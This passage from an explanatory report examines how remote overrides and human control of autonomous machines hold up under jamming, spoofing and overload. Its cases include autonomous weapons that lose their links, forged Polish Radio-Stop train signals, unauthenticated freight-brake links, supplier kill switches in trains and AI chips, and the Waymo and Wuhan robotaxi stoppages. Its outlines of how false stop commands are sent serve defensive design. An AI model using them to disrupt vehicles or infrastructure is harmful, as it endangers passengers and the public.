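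The range of these drones has increased quickly. Kirichenko gives a typical limit of 10 km in early 2025, though newer models could fly farther. Sutea reports that by February 2026 they could strike more than 30 km away, and one Ukrainian unit had a model with a range of about 40 km. Ukraine had approved more than 80 domestic designs.

Fibre-optic cable weakens the argument that jamming leaves no alternative to autonomous weapons. Unless the cable breaks, an operator can watch the target and call off the attack until the last moment. But a cable doesn't suit an aircraft that flies hundreds of kilometres or a group of drones whose paths keep crossing.

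### What the American rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of its policy Directive 3000.09, included a rule on lost links for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. These weapons are meant to attack only targets that a person has selected. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", they must not select and attack targets that had "not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

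The clause remained after administrative changes in 2017, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the whole directive and omits the clause.

Under the 2023 version, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A weapon that does so only after losing contact has an autonomous mode and generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Removing the clause may have changed less in practice than it appears, because the 2012 version also let senior officials approve weapons that did not comply. Still, engineers and testers lost an explicit rule they could check by disconnecting the link.

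A more general rule still applies to some of the same cases. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator, so if the link is down it must end the attack. But losing the link does not itself trigger this rule, so a weapon that can finish within its limits may continue.

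Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the policy, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area is new. He concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. These limits still work without a link if the weapon can measure both. An accurate clock is easy to carry, but under jamming the weapon may not know where it is.

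The directive also treats jamming and degraded communications as possible causes of "failure", and designers must make failures less likely and less harmful. They must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while ensuring the weapon can still carry out its mission.

#### Supervising a defensive weapon from a distance

Some defensive weapons, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, can select targets under an operator's supervision without the special approval. The 2012 version allowed this only where people were present at the site or on the vehicle. Scharre explains that they could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also lets such weapons defend uncrewed vehicles and sites some distance away, which removes a backup that did not depend on a link.

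Under the directive's definitions, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop its attacks before they cause unacceptable damage, even after a failure, and failures include jamming. A weapon that people can stop only by radio seems not to meet this definition once an opponent jams the signal. An onboard limit or an expiring permission could restrict the damage, but neither would let an operator intervene in a particular attack.

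#### A replacement ordered in 2026

The 2023 version may not apply for much longer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes a wider policy that speeds up military use of AI but also calls for systems to be reliable and controllable. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for revising the definitions without starting again. A designer should check for a newer version before relying on the 2023 rules.

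In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to a hurried rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. He asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if it shortened testing or restricted operators' judgement. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

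Congress already has some oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and give the reasons. Draft legislation would go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon.

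### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and restrict all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A weapon that searches for new targets after losing contact could be banned as unpredictable if its users cannot foresee what it will find. If it searches for people, it would be banned even if its effects were predictable.

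Countries discussed such rules in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. It said 163 states had called for this in a UN resolution the month before. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

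About 100 countries at the conference supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so for now a weapon that has lost contact falls under the general law of war and any national policy.

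### Military need and human judgement

A basic military argument for autonomy is that an opponent can disable a weapon that needs constant contact by jamming its link, and one jammer may disable many weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and that they could operate where communications are degraded or unavailable.

Supporters also argue that people may be too slow. An American targeting manual revised in April 2026 warns that the speed of future war and opponents' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A better link would not solve this, because the person would still need time to respond. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human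 is always involved in critical decisions.

There is also a humanitarian argument for automation. A 2018 US government paper, described by the Congressional Research Service, argues that automated targeting can be more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. A drone that holds its course through jamming might be safer than one that drifts away with a live warhead.

The main argument against letting a weapon attack without a link is that people can no longer correct it if circumstances change. A family may enter the target building, a soldier may surrender, or a commander may withdraw the order. The weapon must then detect the change itself or carry out an outdated decision.

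A weapon's software may also be less accurate out of contact than it was in tests. An opponent who jams the link may use decoys and camouflage too, and CSIS notes that recognition software needs continuous updates to keep up with them. The weapon should therefore be judged by its error rate in jammed areas, just as remote supervision should be judged by the chance of getting an answer during a power cut.

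The evidence from Ukraine suggests that drones benefit greatly from being able to navigate and follow targets without a link. But people still made the decisions to attack, so the reported success rates do not show how well a drone would choose targets itself. Military need is therefore a strong argument for onboard guidance, but a much weaker one for letting a weapon search for a new target after it loses contact.

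### Following a target or choosing a new one

When a drone follows a vehicle that its operator selected, it mainly has to keep track of one object for a short time. To choose a new target, it has to distinguish enemy vehicles from everything else in the area, and even a small error rate can do great harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area contains 10 enemy vehicles and 200 civilian ones. Software that recognises 90 per cent of the enemy vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian ones for targets would pick out 9 enemy vehicles and 4 civilian ones, so almost a third of the vehicles it selected would be civilian.

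The 2023 directive draws a similar boundary. An operator can select an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Selecting a model of tank is not enough, because a weapon that may attack any tank of that model it finds is selecting the target itself.

The boundary is less clear for missiles that find their target after launch. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in view when the missile's sensor switches on. Those procedures rely on information that can become outdated, and the longer the missile flies without contact, the more likely something else has moved into view.

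Following a chosen target carries a similar risk. In the earlier example, the drone needs 40 seconds to cover the last kilometre, and in that time a person walking at 1.4 metres per second can move 56 metres closer to the target. The operator's decision should therefore expire after a set time. It should also expire if the drone loses sight of the target, because a vehicle that comes out from behind a building may not be the one the operator chose.

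A working link does not guarantee that a person chooses the target. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as part of an autonomous weapon. A person at headquarters who has only a few seconds to approve each of the software's suggestions may judge them poorly, even over an excellent link.

The table suggests which decisions a weapon should make after losing contact. It is stricter than American policy, which allows senior officials to approve weapons that choose their own targets.

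| Decision | Suggested rule without a link |
|---|---|
| Navigate and avoid obstacles | On board |
| Call off an attack | On board, at any time |
| Finish an attack on a chosen target | On board, within limits on time and area, while the target stays in view |
| Resume an attack after losing sight of the target | Wait for a person |
| Choose a new target | Wait for a person |
| Intercept incoming missiles | On board, if a person has switched the defence on for a limited time and area |

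Missile defence is an exception because there may be too little time to ask a person for approval, even over a perfect link. People can still decide when to switch it on and which part of the sky it covers. They also need to keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of that area, since a jammed link may prevent them from stopping a mistaken launch.

A drone that aborts an attack still carries explosives. Flying home could endanger its own side, particularly if it has also lost satellite navigation, and landing elsewhere could leave a live weapon for a civilian to find. Its designers therefore need a way to make the warhead safe without the link, and its operators need to choose before launch where it will come down.

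## Protecting the override from false or unauthorised commands

An opponent who cannot block an override may try to forge one. If the delivery van obeys every stop order it receives, anyone who can imitate the order can strand it. The remote centre can add checks on who is giving the order, but each check may also reject an order from an authorised operator.

### The always/never problem

American nuclear weapons engineers call this conflict the always/never problem. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never work because of an accident or an order from anyone else. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber operations and nuclear weapons* explains why meeting one requirement better tends to make the other harder to meet. Someone is more likely to launch a weapon by mistake if it is ready to launch at a moment's notice, but if it has many safeguards against unauthorised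 launch, an enemy is more likely to destroy or disable it before its owners can use it.

The best-known safeguard is the permissive action link, a lock inside a nuclear weapon that opens only with the right code. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, the Eisenhower administration had shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies, and the Kennedy administration wanted greater assurance that nobody could use them without the president's consent. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed the lock so that a person who got hold of a weapon could not set it off.

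Sandia made the film about its own work, and the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, calls it a sophisticated public relations effort. But the film also includes interviews with internal critics and, as the website The President and the Bomb notes, covers the military's resistance to the safety features. In 1974, more than a decade after work on the locks began, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that a variety of tactical nuclear weapons still lacked them.

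Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 crews had to confirm a code of eight zeros as part of their launch checklists. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a missile. If Blair was right, every crew knew the code, so the lock was unlikely to block a launch in an emergency but gave little protection against an unauthorised launch by a crew.

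### How safeguards block genuine orders

*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) separates technical controls, such as coded locks, from procedures that limit mistakes and deliberate misuse. The van's designers could use both, and the two can fail in different ways.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How it can block a genuine order |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Orders from outsiders | The van or the centre has an outdated key |
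| Two-person approval | One employee's mistake or malice | The second person is away or hesitates |
| Code check | Forged or altered orders | Someone mistypes the code, or the two ends disagree about it |

Suppose the keys match 99.9 per cent of the time, the second person approves in time 95 per cent of the time, and the code check accepts 99.5 per cent of genuine orders. Multiplying the three gives 94.4 per cent, so about one genuine stop order in 18 fails even when the link is perfect. Without the second person, only about one in 170 would fail, so a designer should reserve two-person approval for orders that can wait.

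### False stops on Polish railways

In August 1980, a Polish freight train set off without permission towards an oncoming passenger train near Otłoczyn. The signallers knew the trains were about to collide but had no way to stop either one, and 67 people died. According to Z Biegiem Szyn's *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), the collision led Poland to adopt Radio-Stop, a radio signal that makes trains brake automatically.

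The radio signal that triggers emergency stops on Polish trains carries no reliable proof of who sent it. On the evening of 25 August 2023, someone sent it repeatedly near Szczecin, and the Russian national anthem played over railway radios. False signals in several regions stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains that weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, but the false signals continued.

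A government official blamed Russia for the disruption of Poland's train system, but the deputy coordinator of the security services said no information showed this. *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (Notes from Poland, 2023) reports that a leading cybersecurity website thought the incidents were most likely a prank. The system was open to both hostile states and pranksters. Poland's rail regulator had counted between 482 and 709 unauthorised stop signals in each of the previous five years, and said in its 2018 report that some came from thieves who stopped freight trains to steal fuel and aggregate.

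The problem has since grown. The State Commission on Railway Accident Investigation's *Annual Report 2024* gives the network manager's count of 1,033 stop signals that year. Outsiders sent 806, drivers or signallers sent 164 without justification, and 63 were legitimate. Perfect authentication would have blocked the outsiders' signals but not the unjustified ones from staff, who had the authority to send them. It would have raised the legitimate share from 6 to 28 per cent.

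Polish officials disagree about how dangerous a false stop is. In August 2023, the head of the network manager said that such stops never affect safety and delay passenger trains by between less than a minute and a little over ten minutes (Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*). After the arrest of a man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year, the security agency ABW described a risk of a large-scale disaster but did not explain how one might happen (*Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*). The network manager's claim that false stops never affect safety is still too strong, since hard braking can throw standing passengers off their feet.

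Staff stop the train before checking whether the signal was genuine. Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* quotes the head of the network manager as saying that the signaller and driver contact each other at once, and that trains continue within minutes if the signal was false. This keeps delays short, but people who deal with hundreds of false signals may eventually dismiss a real one and let the train go too soon.

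### A weak brake link on American freight trains

Long American freight trains carry a device on the last wagon that reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes at the rear. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that the link does not properly authenticate brake commands, so an attacker could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail.

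The link can detect a message damaged by interference, but it does not verify who sent the message. As with the Polish signal, a sender can therefore easily trigger the brakes without proving their identity. The American case also shows that a command to brake can itself damage a train's ability to brake.

CISA knew of no attacks that used the weakness, and an attacker could not exploit it over the internet. The weakness will be slow to fix because it is in a standard that several manufacturers share. Siemens, one of them, says no software fix is planned. The railway industry is working on new equipment and protocols instead.

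### How much proof a stop order needs

Suppose a machine receives a stop order that might be false. Let q be the chance that the order is genuine, F the harm of obeying a false order and G the harm of ignoring a genuine one. Obeying does less harm on average if

q > F / (F + G).

In Poland in 2024, q was 63/1,033, or 0.061. Obeying every signal was therefore the better policy if ignoring a genuine one would have done more than about 15 times as much harm as a false stop. It very likely would have, since the choice is usually between a short delay and a possible collision. Z Biegiem Szyn reports an earlier count by Poland's audit office that supports the same conclusion. From 2012 to mid-2017, the signal prevented 58 accidents, and the network manager recorded 1,873 unauthorised uses, about 32 for each accident prevented.

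The table applies the formula to the van, with illustrative harms.

| Order | Harm if false and obeyed | Harm if genuine and ignored | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in a quiet side street | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Stop on a fast road with a car close behind | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Stop on a level crossing | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Start moving | 50 | 1 | 98% |

Every stop order in the table needs less proof than the order to move, but an order to stop on a level crossing still needs a lot. So does an order that ends the activity of a machine with no safe way to stop, such as an order to destroy a rocket or land a drone immediately.

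The van can also adjust its response to how well a stop order is verified. If the order passes every check, the van stops as quickly as traffic allows. If the order fails one check but might still be genuine, the van slows down, pulls in at the next suitable place and requests confirmation from the centre. A false order handled this way delays the van by a few minutes but does not cause an emergency stop in traffic.

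Past values of q become unreliable once attackers discover a channel, because they can send any number of false orders, while real emergencies limit the number of genuine ones. If a van receives one genuine stop order a year and 99 false ones, q is 0.01, below even the threshold for a quiet street. An order to the whole fleet needs more proof than an order to one van, because a false order would leave vans across the city blocking traffic. Any employee might be allowed to stop a single van, while stopping all 1,000 could require two people.

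### Proving who sent an order and when

One standard form of proof is a message authentication code. The centre and the van share a secret key. The centre combines the key with the order to calculate a short tag, which it sends with the order. The van repeats the calculation and accepts the order only if the tags match, so an attacker without the key can only guess the tag.

If the tag has n bits, each guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of success. With 32 bits, that is about 1 in 4.3 billion. At ten guesses a second per van, an attacker would need 13.6 years on average to stop one van, but an attacker targeting 1,000 vans at once would stop the first after about five days on average. With a 64-bit tag, those five days would become about 58 million years. The extra 32 bits take 3.2 milliseconds to send at 10 kilobits per second, the rate in the earlier jamming example.

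Strong authentication adds almost no delay. Managing the keys is harder. If all the vans in a fleet share one key, a thief who extracts it from one van can stop the whole fleet, so each van needs its own. With digital signatures, the van stores only a public key, which can check an order but cannot create one, so stealing a van does not help a thief forge orders.

A valid tag or signature does not show that an order is new. An attacker could record a genuine stop order and replay it a week later. Each of the usual freshness checks can also reject an order that is genuine and new.

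| Check | How it works | When it rejects a genuine order |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamp | The van refuses orders older than a few seconds | The van's clock is wrong |
| Counter | Each order has a higher number than the last | The centre restores an old backup and reuses low numbers |
| Challenge | The order must repeat a random number the van has just sent | The van's outgoing link has failed |

A counter can also fail if an attacker records an order while preventing the van from receiving it. The order's number is still unused, so the van will accept it later. A challenge prevents this, and the van can avoid an extra round trip by including a new challenge in every heartbeat. The van should require the challenge for movement orders. For stop orders, it could also accept a valid counter with a generous time limit, so that a broken outgoing link does not prevent a stop.

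### Keeping stop and movement authority separate

The centre can use one key for stop orders and another for movement orders. Someone who steals the stop key can strand vans but cannot set them moving. The centre can also let more people stop the vans.

Suppose two supervisors are each free to act in time on 95 per cent of occasions, independently of each other. At least one is then available on 99.75 per cent of occasions, and both on 90.25 per cent. Requiring both to approve a stop would therefore make genuine stops fail for lack of staff 39 times as often as letting either supervisor stop the van. Requiring both is reasonable for restarting a parked van, although about one restart in ten would have to wait.

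Waiting is not acceptable if the van has stopped on railway tracks. One person could be authorised to give a narrow order, such as "clear the crossing". The van would carry it out at low speed, using its own obstacle detection, and then stop again.

A physical stop button on the van needs no link and no key. Anyone who presses it must be beside the van, so an attacker can stop only one van at a time and may be seen doing it. Robbers could still use it, as the Polish thieves used the radio signal. The button should therefore stop the van without unlocking its cargo or letting anyone restart it, although police and firefighters may need a separate control to move it.

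Logs help the operator find out who misused an override. In 2021, Polish railways recorded 706 uses of the stop signal, and investigators could not identify the sender in 460 of them, according to Z Biegiem Szyn. The van and the centre should each record every order, including rejected ones, with the person and key behind it and the result, so that an insider cannot erase the only copy. A series of rejections may mean that someone is attacking the van, or that the van has the wrong key and will refuse the next genuine stop order.

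### Replacing keys on machines that are offline

Operators replace the keys that authenticate commands regularly, and immediately after a theft. If 2 per cent of a fleet of 1,000 vans are switched off at any time, about 20 will miss each change. When one of them starts up, it may still have the old key, and would then reject a stop order from the centre.

The simplest solution is to keep a van parked until it has received the current keys and acknowledged a test order. A van that loses contact during a trip can keep accepting the old stop key until it parks. A thief with that key could stop the van until then, but that is usually less dangerous than a van that nobody can stop. The van should not keep accepting an old movement key.

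The van also has to check that a new key is genuine. It can do this if the centre approves each replacement with a separate master key, used only for that purpose. The centre should store the master key offline with a backup, because losing it could mean sending a technician to every van.

Replacement can be slow when many companies own the equipment, as in Poland. The infrastructure ministry told parliament that the network manager had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could handle a harder-to-imitate signal, and that it planned to start studying that signal that year (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). A digital radio system that allows coded signals covered about 1,600 km of line, and a project to install it on roughly 13,800 km had no completion date. The railway cannot switch off the old system until the digital one is running. Until then, trains that accept the old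 signal remain exposed to false signals, even if they also have new radios.

### Overrides held by makers and suppliers

A machine's maker may also be able to stop it, either with an explicit shutdown command or through a software update that adds a new reason to stop. A designer who protects the stop key but not the update system therefore leaves a second override unprotected.

Zubrzycka-Wasil, in *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, describes trains that would not run after a rival of their manufacturer had serviced them, although they appeared to be in working order. The rival hired hackers, who reported that the software immobilised a train under certain conditions, such as spending more than ten days at a competitor's workshop. Their findings suggested that the manufacturer might have done this deliberately to win back maintenance work. Poland's audit office, where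 Zubrzycka-Wasil works, did not investigate the claim. If the findings are right, disconnecting the trains from the manufacturer would not have prevented the shutdowns, because the instruction was already in their software.

Connected buses have raised a similar concern. In 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a Chinese-made electric bus and found that the maker could reach its battery and power controls over a mobile connection. Ruter concluded that the maker could in theory stop the bus, but did not report that the maker had ever done so. Solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, could pose a greater risk, because a supplier able to switch off many at once could disrupt electricity even for people who do not own one.

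Buyers can ask a supplier for a list of everyone who can stop or update the machine, then test whether the machine keeps working when they disconnect the supplier's link. They can also require their own approval for each update and install it on a few machines first. These steps limit what a supplier can do later, but a hidden condition like the one alleged in Poland may be found only if an independent expert examines the software.

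### The dispute over AI chips

In 2025, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, of building remote shutdown and tracking functions into its products. The accusation centred on the H20, a chip made for China, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. Meanwhile, some American policymakers and commentators were proposing to make such controls compulsory. Nvidia denied that its chips had these controls and argued against ever adding them.

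In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a built-in shutdown would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, in chips that run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It says the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, had fundamental flaws and undermined users' confidence. Nvidia compares a compulsory switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and accepts remote controls only as optional software under the user's control, like the feature that wipes a lost phone.

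Supporters of tighter controls point to smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. The American agency that enforces export rules has few resources to trace them. A control that the user can turn off, as on a phone, would not help, because the user may be the smuggler.

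The main American bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where chips are. In one method, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 150 km of distance. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Beijing, because Beijing is about 4,300 km away and a reply from there would take at least 29 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because an ordinary network delay could explain it.

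The semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Days later, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill had won final approval for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

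The act would make it possible to locate smuggled chips but not to turn them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence and verify it before connecting. If the licences had to be renewed, this would be a form of expiring permission, and a failure at the licensing service could stop legitimate chips everywhere.

Nvidia's objection is strongest against a secret command that can shut down chips immediately, because a thief with one stolen key could do enormous harm. It is much weaker against a location check, which cannot disable a chip. A licence falls between the two, and would be less dangerous if owners knew about it, if it lasted for months, and if its expiry blocked new work without interrupting work in progress. The Clipper Chip's failure is a good reason to have outsiders test such a design, but it does not show that every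 design must fail.

If the delivery van's driving computer needed a licence of this kind, the van would depend on a second link that its operator did not control. The designer would have to make sure the licence could never expire during a trip.

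## Staffing the remote side and preparing for a whole fleet to call at once

A driverless van can have a fast, well-protected link and still get no help, because everyone at the remote centre is busy with other vans. The number of people the centre needs depends on how long each van can be left alone, how long each request takes and how many requests arrive at once.

### How many machines one person can support

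Robotics researchers call the time a machine can work without attention its neglect time, and the time a person spends on it when it does need attention the interaction time. The most machines one person can support, which they call the fan-out, is

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

The times in the table are illustrative.

| Kind of support | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
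|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | None | The whole trip | 1 |
| Guiding a robot between waypoints | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 |
| Answering a robotaxi's questions | 59.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 120 |

The interaction time must include loading the pictures, understanding the car's request and giving the answer. The practical number of machines per person is lower than the formula allows, because someone supporting the maximum is never free, so any two requests that overlap will cause a delay.

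In early 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars. If each car made one 30-second request an hour, 25 agents would be busy and 45 would be free. Not all of the 70 handle routine questions, because they include a team in the United States that deals with collisions and the police, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 294 employees working 40 hours a week, so a company of this size also has many off-duty staff it might call in.

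The request rate in this example is invented because none of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey disclosed how often remote staff help their vehicles, according to Axios. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell whether 43 cars per agent is cautious or reckless. The ratio may also have changed, because Waymo had expanded to 15 American cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

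Requests cluster by chance. If cars request help independently, the number of requests in progress follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 25, more than 35 would be in progress about 2 per cent of the time and more than 40 about 0.2 per cent of the time. Small fleets need more staff per car. A fleet of 120 cars would keep one agent busy on average, but would need three agents to keep requests from outnumbering them more than about 2 per cent of the time. That is one agent for every 40 cars, compared with one for every 86 in the large fleet with 35 agents.

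By this calculation, 70 agents are plenty for 3,000 cars, but that assumes the cars' problems are unrelated.

### When a whole city asks

Suppose a blackout leads 800 cars in one city to ask for help every four minutes, while the other 2,200 cars elsewhere ask once an hour. The 800 cars make 12,000 requests an hour and the rest make 2,200, for a total of 14,200. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 agents can handle 8,400 an hour. The backlog grows by 5,800 an hour, and after the first hour a new request would wait about 41 minutes.

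This assumes that the cars keep sending requests while earlier ones are still open. If each car sends one request and waits at the junction, it can't reach the next dark light and ask again, which limits the queue. Once requests and answers balance, the average wait would be about 3.6 minutes, with about 380 of the 800 cars waiting at any moment.

The result depends heavily on how long an agent spends on each request. During a blackout, junctions are crowded and police may be directing traffic, so an agent may need longer to understand the scene. If each blackout request takes two minutes instead of 30 seconds, the wait rises to about 24 minutes, and nearly 690 of the 800 cars are standing still.

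The queue can also grow faster than managers can respond. If a car can wait one minute before it seriously obstructs traffic, the centre, which clears 140 requests a minute, can have about 140 waiting and still answer them in time. A backlog that grows by 5,800 an hour passes 140 in less than 90 seconds. In that time, the chance of a timely answer, which determines whether a car should ask at all, could fall from nearly certain to nearly zero.

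### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

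KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were unable to move for two minutes or longer. The Voice of San Francisco counted almost 1,600 stoppages. The figures probably describe stoppages rather than separate cars, because Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city, according to Fortune, so some must have stopped more than once.

The SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, lists at least three stopped cars that blocked emergency services. One or more of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo told KQED that its crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, and that first responders had moved two by hand.

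People trying to report these problems also had to wait. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law was due to limit such waits to 30 seconds from July 2026.

Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. The company says it suspended service as the outage persisted and officials urged people to stay off the streets. The mayor said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road after hearing that some were blocking emergency vehicles (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)). Both accounts could be true, but a public timeline would show how long the company waited. At a January meeting with state regulators, Waymo's representative declined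 to give a timeline or say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)).

#### What Waymo changed

The most important change reduces the number of requests. Waymo's director of product management said the company can now tell all its cars about a regional outage, so that at dark traffic lights they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)). The company also told a city hearing in March that it had given its hotline staff more training, introduced a triage system for urgent problems and improved its ability to add staff in a major incident. It would not say how many people it had added, or commit to the fire and emergency departments' recommendation that it connect its software to the city's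 "avoid the area" alerts.

City supervisors criticised Waymo for relying on agents in the Philippines. The company replied that the agents' location had made no difference. That is plausible, since the cars were waiting minutes for an answer. A remote centre in San Francisco might also have lost power.

#### What the critics wanted

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure", apparently rather than a software fault in the cars. He said Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble. He is right about why the requests went unanswered, but the cars' software design also contributed to the overload by generating those requests, often at junctions the software could cross safely.

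Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup operations for catastrophic failures. The Cyprus Mail reported that she and Koopman both wanted companies to need further permits once their fleets grow beyond a certain size. A threshold based on fleet size makes sense, because a procedure that causes a few short delays with 50 cars can block a city when there are 800. Koopman also wanted proof that the companies could handle an earthquake, which would damage roads and phone networks as well as cut the power.

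In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor handling of the queue may have made the shortage worse. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that can't move until they have freed the one in front. Smith called this speculation. Waymo later decided to add triage, which fits his suggestion but does not confirm it.

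Smith also asked whether the cars could have received help if the blackout had disabled wireless communications. Waymo's account suggests that the links kept working, so the San Francisco blackout tested how the service copes with overloaded staff but not with a lost link. An earthquake might cause both problems.

### The stopped robotaxis in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 had stopped (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Later reports give figures from roughly 80 to 200. Police reported no injuries, although other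 vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars.

Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Their doors opened, but passengers had fast traffic on both sides. One car's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came (Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*). Another passenger said the system repeatedly cut off emergency calls from the car, and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At least one passenger got through within seconds of pressing the button, but even an answered call did not necessarily bring anyone to the car.

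#### The official finding and the unofficial ones

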